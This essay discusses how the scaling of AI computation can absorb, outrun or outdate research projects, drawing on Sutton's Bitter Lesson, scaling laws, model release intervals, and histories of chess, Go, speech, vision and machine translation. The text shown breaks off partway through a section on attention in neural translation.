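# Which research projects gain from the scaling of AI, and which are overtaken by it before they are finished

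## Three ways a research project is overtaken

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay on seventy years of research in artificial intelligence (AI), the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that most researchers had worked as if the computation available to them were constant, although massively more becomes available over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project". He attributed this growth to the steadily falling price of computation, and argued for general methods over hand-built knowledge.

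The remark makes the choice of a project partly a question of timing. Testing two methods at the start doesn't settle which to use, because the better one may be the worse one by the end if only the other improves with more computation. So the researcher has to guess what other people's AI will be able to do when the work is finished, and for some time after that. Sutton had AI researchers in mind, but by 2026 mathematicians and physicists have to make the same guess, since AI systems now solve open problems in their fields too.

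### Training, computation, general models and scaffolds

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training program sets the parameters by giving the model an example, measuring how far its output is from the right one, shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right output is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

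Computation (often "compute") is the number of arithmetic operations all this takes. Running a finished model also takes computation, and letting it work longer on a question often produces a better answer. Scaling means improving models by using more computation and data to train or run them.

A general model, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is one that people use for many tasks it was not specifically built for. People often build a scaffold of prompts, tools and program code around such a model to make it better at a particular task. A scaffold for reading contracts might split a long document into pages, ask the model the same question about each page, and compare the answers.

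### Absorbed, outrun, outdated

A project is *absorbed* when a general model can do its task as well or better without the project's contribution. For example, a team might spend eighteen months on a program to extract drug doses from hospital discharge letters, using its own grammar rules and thousands of hand-labelled letters. If a new general model in month fourteen could do the job from a one-paragraph instruction with fewer mistakes, hospitals would have no reason to install the team's program, even though it still works.

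Businesses have this problem too. In Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?*, the company founder Shagun Ohri warned against any advantage that "depends on someone else's model remaining bad at something". Srijan A, a software developer in the same article, described spending months on an internal tool before the underlying models improved so much that the problem it was meant to solve went away.

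A project is *outrun* when AI, or someone with better AI tools, reaches its result first or at far lower cost. For example, a doctoral student might be two years into proving a conjecture about networks when a company posts a proof that its model found over a weekend. The theorem is as interesting as before, but the student can no longer be the one who proved it. CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026, solved two open problems about black holes during testing. A group of 1,000 agents (copies of the model that work through a task on their own) also took 30 hours to translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that computers can verify, the sort of job that mathematicians expect to take years.

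A finding is *outdated* when it held only for models no longer in use. For example, a group might accurately measure how often a popular chatbot changes its answer when a user rephrases the question. By the time the paper appears eleven months later, the developer has withdrawn the chatbot, and its successors hardly show the effect.

A project can be overtaken in more than one of these ways. If the hospital team also publishes a comparison between its program and the general models of month three, the program is absorbed and the comparison is outdated. The distinction still matters because the damage differs. When a project is absorbed, its method is no longer needed, but the problem is solved. A researcher who is outrun loses priority, or the justification for the expense, though a second, independent route to the same result may have some value. The damage to an outdated finding depends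 on whether newer models behave like the old ones.

### The scaling law, and what it leaves open

Researchers can predict one aspect of scaling rather well. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to computation, data or size, and in its simplest form it reads

error = a × C^(−α)

Here C is the computation used for training. The exponent α (alpha) is a small positive number that determines how fast the error falls as C grows. The constant a is the error at C = 1, so its value depends on the unit used to measure computation.

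Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted this formula to language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and found an α of about 0.050. They measured error as cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of test text. A model that was always certain of the right token would score zero.

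Ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a fall of about 11%. A hundred times the computation reduces the error by about 21%, and halving it takes 2^20 times the computation, roughly a million. If computation is measured in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10^19 operations each), the unit Kaplan and colleagues used, a is about 2.66. This is the loss with one petaflop-day, and it means the model gives the right next token a probability of about 7%, taken as a geometric mean. With ten petaflop-days, the loss is about 2.37 and the probability is a little over 9%.

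The relation was attractive because it held across eight orders of magnitude of computation, even though that looks like a poor return on ten times the money. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it flattening at the upper end, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. They also found that the network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, changed the loss by only a few percent over a wide range. Later researchers refitted the constants, so the 2020 numbers are mainly of historical interest.

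The law relates error to computation, so someone planning a project cannot use it alone to predict when error will fall to a given level. That also depends on how fast developers increase their spending and how much they improve their methods. A bigger limitation is that a smooth fall in average error does not show when any given task will become doable.

Part of the reason is that the loss averages over all the text in the test set, and the tokens that decide whether a drug dose is right are a tiny share of it. Errors also compound over many steps. If a calculation has 50 steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole calculation comes out right with probability p^50, which is about 0.5% when p is 0.90, 8% when p is 0.95, and 61% when p is 0.99. A researcher who tests the model when p is 0.90 will conclude that it can't do the task, but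 after two modest improvements it will succeed more than half the time.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which models stayed near chance up to some threshold of scale and then improved sharply. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 reached this threshold at about 2 × 10^22 training operations and Google's LaMDA at about 10^23. The threshold in one family of models was therefore a poor guide to the threshold in another, even on the same task.

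For six of the tasks, Wei and colleagues also looked at the loss and found that it improved in small models whose scores were still flat, so harsh scoring hides some progress. They did not think this explained everything, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where a model picks from a few options and does not have to get a long answer entirely right. The loss also did not let them predict where a jump would come. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) still contrasted well-established laws for the loss with a much less conclusive literature on specific abilities.

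One case in Wei and colleagues' survey is close to a controlled experiment in being absorbed. In the Word in Context test, a model sees the same word in two sentences and judges whether it means the same thing in both. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 operations, did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers reasonably suspected the model's design, or its objective of predicting text from left to right, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. In 2022, Google's PaLM scored above chance with roughly eight times the computation and no such redesign. Anyone who had started building the two-directional model in 2020 just to pass this test would have had about two years before the reason for it disappeared. They could not have predicted this from the evidence available in 2020, because scores would have been flat up to the largest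 existing model whether the next model would succeed or none ever would.

### Project lengths and release intervals

The number of new models that arrive during a project depends on its length, which varies a great deal between fields. We assume round figures of nine months from idea to finished paper in machine learning, three years for a grant, and five years for a doctorate.

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) dates 67 flagship releases by seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic's average gap between major releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 days to 52 and then 35 over the same years. Across all seven developers, the gap between releases was only 8 days in the first half of 2026, but Segreto attributes much of that to the growing number of companies.

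These counts depend heavily on what qualifies as a major release. *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (Sullivan, 2026), an Arabic version of an article on why AI releases are so frequent, gives a gap of 46 days between releases for both companies in the first half of 2026. In the second half, up to September, Anthropic's gap shortened to 26 days and OpenAI's lengthened to 51. Sullivan adds that many releases are cheaper or repackaged versions of an earlier flagship, and that the time between wholly new flagships hardly changed during the year.

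OpenAI's calendar supports the slower count. Consider a nine-month project that began on 11 December 2025, when the company released GPT-5.2:

- GPT-5.3-Codex came out on 5 February and GPT-5.4 on 5 March.
- GPT-5.5 followed on 23 April, which Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, linked to fierce competition for business customers.
- GPT-5.6 arrived on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported.
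- GPT-6 Astra came on 3 September, by Mint's dating, about a week before the project was due to end.

That makes five successors, on average 53 days apart, from one company.

Google's releases have been less regular. It released four of its small Flash models in 106 days, but its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, due in June, had still not appeared by early September (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). In the autumn, Google released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks. The fourth replaced Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had introduced only on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

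Many releases change little, so how often the best model changes is more informative. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in early July that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model had changed 17 times from February 2024 to early July, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

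The table applies these rates to the three assumed project lengths.

| Project | Assumed length | Anthropic releases at the 2024 pace (Segreto) | Anthropic releases at the early-2026 pace (Segreto) | Changes of leading model, one per seven weeks (The Decoder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 9 months | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Grant | 3 years | 9 | 38 | 22 |
| Doctorate | 5 years | 16 | 63 | 37 |

The lower rows are extrapolations and are less reliable than the top one. Segreto suspects that part of the recent speed-up was a one-time change, as companies stopped saving everything for a yearly flagship, and The Decoder notes that the jumps between leaders have become smaller as well as more frequent. The past is a more reliable guide for the doctorate. A student who submits a thesis in December 2026 after five years of work chose the topic fifteen months before GPT-4 was released.

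This pace most affects findings about particular models. Vercel, a company that passes developers' requests on to many models, found that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks (TechRadar, *Teams are moving to new models*, 2026). If use kept falling at that rate, it would be at one or two percent of its peak by the end of a nine-month study. Vercel's customers are software teams that can switch models by changing a setting, so hospitals or government offices probably move more slowly. The decline is uneven even among Vercel's customers, since about a fifth of the teams still used Claude Haiku 4.5 when it was about a year old.

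## The case for general methods that use more computation

Sutton's essay has become a standard way to judge whether a project is worth starting. Karpathy (2025) reports in *Animals vs Ghosts* that researchers at the leading AI companies routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits from added computation without further work.

### The argument and the criterion

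Sutton argued that because the price of computation falls exponentially, a method that can use more of it gets better even if nobody has a new idea. Researchers who need results soon instead build what people already know about the subject into their programs, such as the principles of chess or the sounds of English. Sutton agreed that this always helps in the short term. In the long run, he argued, the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge makes the program more complicated and harder to scale up. The breakthrough then comes from people who put their computation into search and learning instead.

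Search tries many possibilities and keeps the best, and learning sets a program's parameters from data or experience. Sutton thought that both seem to keep improving however much computation is available, and his criterion is to prefer methods that do. The criterion concerns how fast a method improves, so present scores can't show whether a method meets it. A chess program that meets it may still end up with a great deal of knowledge, as long as the program found that knowledge itself and people didn't enter it by hand.

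How soon a general method overtakes a hand-built system depends on how fast the available computation grows. In *Stanford CS25*, a lecture he gave while at OpenAI, Hyung Won Chung said that the same money buys ten times more computation every five years. Suppose a hand-built system gets 20% of cases wrong and can't improve, while a general method gets 40% wrong but makes a third fewer errors with every tenfold increase in computation. The general method catches up at about 51 times today's computation. That would take about eight and a half years on a fixed budget, or about two if the budget also quadrupled every year.

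At Chung's rate, a fixed budget buys ten times as much computation after a five-year doctorate, but only 1.4 times as much after nine months of work on a paper. Sutton's remark about the length of a typical project therefore applies to the doctorate, but it applies to the paper only if spending also grows.

### Chess

A chess program searches by listing the legal moves, then the replies to each, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking six half-moves ahead gives nearly two billion lines. A method called alpha-beta skips replies that cannot affect the choice of move, which at best leaves fewer than 90,000 lines.

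Many early chess programmers thought it wasteful to examine every move. They wrote rules that picked out a few plausible moves, as a strong human player seems to do. But such a program never examines a move that its rules reject, and a sacrifice that looks absurd may win the game four moves later.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, found such moves by looking at far more positions. It had 480 special chips and averaged 200 million positions per second, or 36 billion in three minutes. It also followed some lines well beyond its normal depth.

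By then, researchers taking the knowledge-based approach had spent about three decades on computer chess. MIT's 1967 program Mac Hack Six was already better than most casual players, according to *Computer Chess and Search* (1991), and ordered moves and judged positions in more sophisticated ways than its predecessors. The former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik worked for more than twenty years on a program meant to choose moves like a grandmaster, but never produced a competitive player.

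But Deep Blue also contained a lot of chess knowledge. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who wrote notes on Sutton's essay, points out that it judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many based on expert analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if that pawn might soon capture another. That feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. In their slides for the Hot Chips conference, the designers called chip speed "secondary" and set out to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, listed its search, its complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for its success.

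Search mostly replaced human knowledge in choosing which chess moves to examine, but people still wrote the rules for judging positions. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) estimated that a redesigned chip made with a newer manufacturing process would search about 30 million positions per second, up from 2 to 2.5 million in 1997, and might beat the world champion from a desktop computer. The number of evaluation rules would not have grown as fast, because a person had to think of each one.

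### Go

Go has around 250 legal moves in a typical position and no simple way to judge who is ahead, like counting the pieces in chess, so deep search looked hopeless. From the late 1960s, programmers instead wrote libraries of patterns and rules about territory. Sutton argues that all this work proved irrelevant, or worse, once somebody applied search effectively at scale. That began in 2006, when programs such as Crazy Stone and MoGo overtook the hand-built ones, which had led for nearly four decades. The new programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many games from the current position, largely at random, and concentrates on the moves that win most often, so it needs few rules for judging positions. These programs still fell short of the best professionals, but in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined this kind of search with learning, beat the champion Lee Sedol.

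In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described how AlphaGo worked. Training on human games made AlphaGo strong but not superhuman. Searching during play made it much stronger, and playing against itself took it far past human level. It evaluated positions with a learned value function, which estimates who will win, where Deep Blue had used 8,000 features. AlphaZero then started from the rules, without any human games, and played better still.

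Little of this was new in principle. Sutton describes AlphaGo as a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon with an additional innovation in the search. TD-Gammon was a backgammon program of the early 1990s that also learned from its own games. A Go researcher who adopted its method in 1995 would have chosen the right approach but still waited two decades for a champion program. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

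Go was also a favourable case for self-play. Brown explained that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. It doesn't do so outside such games, and applying it to mathematics would lead to very odd behaviour.

### Speech and images

In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA funded a five-year competition to recognise connected speech with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Many entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Their rivals used statistics, and looked for the words that maximise

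P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The last term is how likely the words are in the language. They used a hidden Markov model for the middle term. This model treats speech as a chain of unobserved states, such as the beginning, middle and end of a phoneme. Each state has a probability of leading to the next and of producing a given sound. A program estimates these probabilities from recordings, then searches for the sequence of words with the highest product. More recordings and faster machines therefore improve the result without new knowledge of phonetics.

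Statistical systems were standard in speech recognition by the late 1980s, so the hand-built systems lasted ten to fifteen years. Sutton calls the work on hand-built systems "a colossal waste of researcher's time". That seems too harsh, since the statistical systems still relied on phonemes and pronouncing dictionaries that people had compiled. Neural networks took over in the 2010s and needed less of this hand-compiled knowledge.

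In computer vision, the leading hand-designed feature was SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999. It finds distinctive points in an image, divides the area around each point into a 4 × 4 grid, and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell. This gives 128 numbers per point, which hardly change when the object moves or turns. A separate program then learned to classify images from these numbers.

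A convolutional network instead slides small grids of numbers across the image, and training sets those numbers. In 2012 one such network cut the error on ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, to about 15%, against 26% for the best rival. Within a few years, features that specialists had refined for thirteen years went out of use. But convolution also relies on a human assumption, that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the image. Yan's *Bias is the Absence of Data* recounts how vision transformers, which leave this assumption out, did worse than convolutional networks on limited data but better with much more.

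In all these cases the hand-built approach was the best available for a decade or longer, and many people finished doctorates and published papers on it. The lesson was bitter for the field, but it would have been poor advice for someone who needed a working speech recogniser in 1975.

### Adding structure and taking it out again

Chung's lecture addresses this problem of timing with a sketch of performance against computation for methods with different amounts of structure, meaning assumptions that a person builds in. The method with the most structure performs well with little computation, then levels off. A method with less structure starts badly but overtakes it as computation increases. A method with even less would eventually beat both, but needs more computation than anyone has. Chung advises researchers to add the structure that today's computation, data and algorithms require, and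 to remove it when they improve. He thinks researchers neglect the removal because taking out a component, unlike adding a clever one, usually doesn't get a paper published.

His worked example is the transformer, the network design behind current language models. The original of 2017 had an encoder, which read a sentence in English, and a decoder, which wrote it in German. GPT-style models have only a decoder, which handles input and output as one sequence. Chung identified four assumptions in the older design:

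- Input and output differ enough to need separate parameters.
- The decoder needs a separate mechanism for consulting the input.
- Every layer of the decoder should consult only the encoder's final layer.
- The network should read the input in both directions.

Separate parameters suit translation between two languages better than they suit a chatbot, whose answer in one turn becomes part of the input in the next. A model that reads in both directions must also process the whole conversation again after every turn, whereas a left-to-right model can reuse its earlier work. Chung recalls that in 2018 the two-directional design added perhaps 20 points on a difficult question-answering test, but it made little difference in his later experiments with larger models. He called this evidence "highly anecdotal", but it fits what happened with the Word in Context test, for which GPT-3's developers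 proposed a two-directional model and which PaLM later passed without one.

One of Chung's own results favored a model with more built-in assumptions. When his team at Google gave models extra training on 1,832 academic tasks, an encoder-decoder model gained much more than the decoder-only PaLM, although the team had spent 99% of its time on PaLM. Chung thinks this is because academic tasks tend to have long inputs and short answers, which are easier to grade, and this suits a design with separate parts for input and output. If he is right, a benchmark can make a built-in assumption look more useful than it will be to users.

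Brown gives similar advice about scaffolds. Before OpenAI released its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, developers built scaffolds, complex systems that called GPT-4o many times to get the same effect. The reasoning models needed only the question, and adding a scaffold often made them perform worse. Brown expects the scaffolds around reasoning models to become unnecessary too, along with routers, which send each question to a cheaper or a stronger model. He accepts that both are worth using while they help, but advises developers not to spend six months building something they may have to discard six months later.

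Brown was partly describing his employer's plans, since OpenAI had said that it wanted a single unified model, so his forecast is better informed but less independent. Zhang, in *Language Models will be Scaffolds* (2026), takes nearly the opposite view. In his "recursive language models", a general-purpose scaffold lets a network call itself on parts of a long input, and he argues that the network and scaffold together should be called a language model. Both may be right, because Brown's evidence mainly concerns scaffolds that make up for a particular weakness. Measurements of how much scaffolds still add vary by task.

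In *RL for LLMs* (2026), a set of lecture slides, Brown argues that more of the same computation isn't always enough. He recalls that the annual contest between poker programs had turned into a competition to build bigger models. Despite this growth, his group's program Claudico lost to four professionals in 2015, by an average of 9.1 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hundred hands over 80,000 hands. Its successor Libratus, which also searched during play, beat four professionals in 2017. Reasoning models likewise use more computation while answering. But Brown suspects that this would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, because a model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps.

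### Sutton's doubts about language models

Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, is not convinced that it justifies scaling up language models, though many people cite it for that purpose. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 podcast interview, *Richard Sutton*, he said that these models clearly use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. The supply of human text is limited, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models.

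Sutton uses "experience" to mean a process in which a system acts, observes what happens, and adjusts. A language model learns from what people wrote, and its parameters don't change when a user's reply is unexpected. Sutton also argues that predicting the next token is not a real goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argues, no output is better or worse than another.

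Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience afterwards. Sutton replied that this was possible in principle, but that starting from human knowledge had turned out badly in every earlier case. He speculated that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach.

Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, argued for Sutton's position more strongly than Sutton had. Most of the computation spent on a language model goes into running it, and it learns nothing while it runs. But Patel thinks that imitating people and learning from results are complementary. Models have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training that rewarded correct answers, and that training needed a model that already got some answers right. A program that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write a particular ten-token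 answer about once in 10^47 attempts, so it would practically never earn a reward to learn from.

Karpathy makes the same point with a newborn zebra, which can run within minutes because evolution has already set up its brain. He calls training on internet text "our crappy evolution", a practical substitute for a process nobody can rerun. He accepts much of Sutton's criticism, because people shape the text, the examples and the practice tasks at every stage, but he considers the models "practically" faithful to the lesson compared with most of what came before. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* (2025), is less sympathetic and objects that Sutton uses words such as "goal" and "intelligent" in ways that differ from ordinary usage.

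Both sides cite Go. Sutton stresses that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by using no human games, and Patel stresses that AlphaGo was superhuman even though it used them. AlphaGo also came more than a year earlier, which matters to somebody choosing a project. Language models have since solved open research problems, such as the two about black holes, so Patel's side has the stronger argument about the near term. A system that learns from experience may still overtake them later.

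Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. A system that learned on the job as people do would not need these environments, so if one arrives soon, some of the AI developers' own work will be wasted.

### Chosen cases and flexible definitions

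Sutton chose his cases after he knew which approach had won. A fairer test would start with a list of problems on which people had tried both approaches, and count how often each won. Nielsen suggests some cases that Sutton left out. Nobody trains a neural network to be a pocket calculator or an operating system. He says that better algorithms from human understanding have contributed far more to factoring large integers than faster machines have. He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of calculating how particles interact, are almost hopeless for deep learning unless the researcher builds in the symmetries.

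The calculator is a weaker example than it was, because general models can now write such programs, though the programs themselves are still ordinary code. The physics example is more durable. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind concluded from it that the lesson applies more where knowledge of the subject is weak or hard to express mathematically. The symmetries of a physical theory are exact, unlike rules for recognising a cat. In 2025, the economist Brad DeLong was still asking in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* where the lesson stops applying.

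Some evidence comes from outside the examples Sutton chose. *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, a study of twenty years of papers at the computer vision conference CVPR, found strong adherence to his principles, though researchers may have adopted them partly because they were fashionable. A comparison of methods for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) gives more direct evidence. Across a variety of tasks, general techniques for stabilising training did significantly better than improvements specific to reinforcement learning.

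The word "general" causes more difficulty. Deep Blue counts as a victory for search despite its 8,000 features, and convolutional networks count as a victory for learning although a person put in the convolution. Brooks (2019) raised that objection in *A Better Lesson* within a week of Sutton's essay. The clearest example is language models, which Sutton told Patel are in some ways a classic case of the lesson. He added that if something else overtakes them, that will be another instance of it. Since either outcome would confirm the lesson, it can't help anyone choose between language models and an alternative.

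A researcher can avoid this by applying the criterion before the winner is known. The researcher would hold the human-made parts fixed, give each method ten times the computation, and measure how much each one improves. Deep Blue's search would have done well on this test and its evaluation terms would not have changed, so nobody would need to decide whether the whole machine was general. The test still doesn't show when general methods will win. As Nielsen complains, "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, and in the meantime a hybrid like Deep Blue may be the best thing to build.

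## The case for built-in knowledge and small-scale research

Sutton judged a method by how much it improves with more computation. Brooks, a roboticist, replied that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including electricity and human ingenuity. He wrote that every success so far had needed substantial ingenuity.

### Moving the human work

Brooks argued that learning from data only moves the human work somewhere else. People still design the network and the training procedure, choose the training examples and write the labels. His example was a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which one network for self-driving cars classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, and people can tell red from white in almost any light. An engineer could build in that ability or collect an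 enormous set of labelled photographs that might teach it to a network. Brooks thought the second option builds in just as much knowledge as the first.

He also thought that computation was becoming too expensive. Only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and some chip designers were reporting that the time it took for a single chip's computing power to double was rising from one year to twenty. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, later raised similar objections to the race for larger language models.

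The best answer to Brooks is that people now have to do this work far less often. Suppose a team spends ten person-years on a system for one task. A general model that takes 1,000 person-years but serves 10,000 tasks takes only a tenth of a person-year per task. Brooks wrote that most problems needed their own network design, which was fair in 2019, but general models have made it much less true. His worry about chips has also held up poorly so far. Chung estimates that the same money buys ten times as much computation every five years, which is a doubling about every eighteen months.

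A commenter on Brooks's post thought both men were right, and proposed building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones. The exact symmetries of a physical theory meet this standard, but the early chess programmers' rules for picking plausible moves did not, because they sometimes discarded the best move.

Brooks was right that the human work had moved. People now select training text, write practice tasks and design training procedures, and a small group can contribute to all of these without owning the largest computers.

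### Machine translation after 2005

Machine translation researchers lived through a sudden jump in scale in 2005. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) compares the alarm after ChatGPT with a keynote talk that Franz Och of Google gave at a translation workshop that year. Och's results showed accuracy rising with the number of words in the training data. His largest system used over a trillion words and more than a thousand processor cores, and it beat the best existing systems by a margin that people had thought impossible. One of the paper's four writers was there and recalls doctoral students despairing over their unfinished dissertations.

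Statistical translation used the same formula as statistical speech recognition, with the source sentence in place of the sound. Estimating one factor, the probability of the source sentence given its translation, requires pairs of translated sentences, which are scarce. The other factor, the probability of the translation in its own language, comes from a language model, which can train on any text in that language. By 2007, Google's model had counted short runs of words in two trillion tokens of text. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about the same amount, much as in the later scaling laws.

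Large commercial systems then led the rankings for translation into English for several years. Smaller groups narrowed the gap by pooling their resources and sharing Moses, an open-source system. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware won convincingly using KenLM, a program that let ordinary machines handle very large language models. Saphra and colleagues conclude that differences in scale are temporary, but add that nobody could have foreseen this outcome in 2005.

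A student who began a doctorate on the day of Och's talk would have finished it well before the gap closed in 2013, eight years later. The gap also closed partly because Google's gains became so expensive that well-funded researchers looked for quicker ones elsewhere. Saphra and colleagues themselves note that the computation used for language models has been doubling in less than a year, much faster than in the earlier period. Small groups do catch up with any fixed level of ability. *When will language models be good enough?* cites many reports that open models on modest consumer hardware now approach the performance of the best closed models of late 2025 as coding agents. That is enough for many research questions, but not for a project that depends on having the best model.

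Saphra and colleagues draw four lessons that they think have lasted:

- Scale wins where data is plentiful.
- Poor measures of quality hold back progress, because researchers also use those measures to train systems.
- Human judgement is no gold standard. People's rankings of translations often failed to produce a consistent order, and annotators tend to favour fluent text over accurate text.
- Progress comes in jumps. Neural networks swept the annual translation contests within about two years, Google switched to them in 2016, and research on the statistical method quickly faded.

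The first lesson counts against Brooks's argument. For years, researchers improved statistical translation on small data sets by building in knowledge of syntax and meaning. Google tested the promising ideas at full scale, but its statistical system remained a lookup table of phrases for as long as it was in use. Saphra and colleagues, who want small groups to keep doing research, admit that this work produced no lasting inventions based on syntax or semantics.

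They call a problem evergreen if more computation doesn't remove the difficulty. One is learning from little data, since machine translation is still impossible for most of the world's estimated 7,000 languages. Another is measuring quality, which becomes harder as systems improve and their mistakes become subtler. They recommend measuring what people can do with a system's output, for example how many corrections a translator has to make, or whether a reader can answer questions about the text. They also suggest writing algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available.

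A problem can stay open for decades while new solutions to it replace old ones. A team that builds a translator for a language with little written text may find after two years that a general model does just as well. The text the team collected would stay useful for longer, because others could use it to train or test that general model.

### Ideas that waited for hardware

Researchers had proposed an encoder-decoder network for translation in 1997 and used neural language models in translation by 2006, years before neural networks replaced statistical translation. Saphra and colleagues attribute the delay to the "hardware lottery", a term the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced in a 2020 paper of the same name. An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

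Hooker's main example is the deep neural network. Researchers had the standard training algorithm, backpropagation, by the 1960s and had combined it with convolutional networks by 1989, but the field did not accept deep networks until decades later. Training a deep network is mostly multiplying large matrices. Ordinary processors of the time carried out instructions one at a time and spent much of their time moving numbers to and from memory. Graphics processing units (GPUs), designed for video games, do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

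Brooks had warned that special-purpose chips would lock the field into particular kinds of network, and Hooker gives an early example. Capsule networks were meant to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. A new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers designed for the networks that customers already used. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, which chip designers now favour over alternatives such as text diffusion.

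Hooker accepts that it is hard to know whether a losing idea would have won on different hardware, and capsule networks might have disappeared anyway. But an idea that runs badly on current chips still gains little from growth in computation, because nearly all of that growth comes from those chips.

### Small models that beat large ones

Responding to Sutton's argument in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) agreed that scaling had been the safest way to get better results, but pointed out that newer small models were beating much larger old ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM, which has 22 times as many parameters. She attributed this to cleaner training data and better training methods.

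Comparing the models by parameter count exaggerates the difference between them. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B took about a fifth of Falcon's training computation, although it has only 4% as many parameters. That saving is still impressive, but Meta applied the same improvements to a model with 70 billion parameters, which beat the small one. Hooker's comparisons therefore show that people found better ways to use computation, not that adding more had stopped working.

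Hooker's 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* goes further, arguing that future progress will come more from computation done when a model answers, synthetic data and better interfaces than from adding parameters. The first of these is also scaling, since it uses more computation. Hooker also has a commercial interest in the question, because her company sells alternatives to what she calls brute-force training, as she explained in a 2026 talk, *Adaption Labs — Gradient-Free Continual Learning*. Her evidence does support one kind of small project, the search for methods that get more out of each unit of computation.

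### Four small projects that grew

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention in 2014 as a way to translate long sentences. (Cho later wrote *First Tragedy, then Parse* with Saphra.) They trained each of their main models for about five days on a single GPU. Earlier networks had squeezed the whole source sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length. With attention, the network gives every source word a weight before it writes each new word, and uses the weighted average

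c = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

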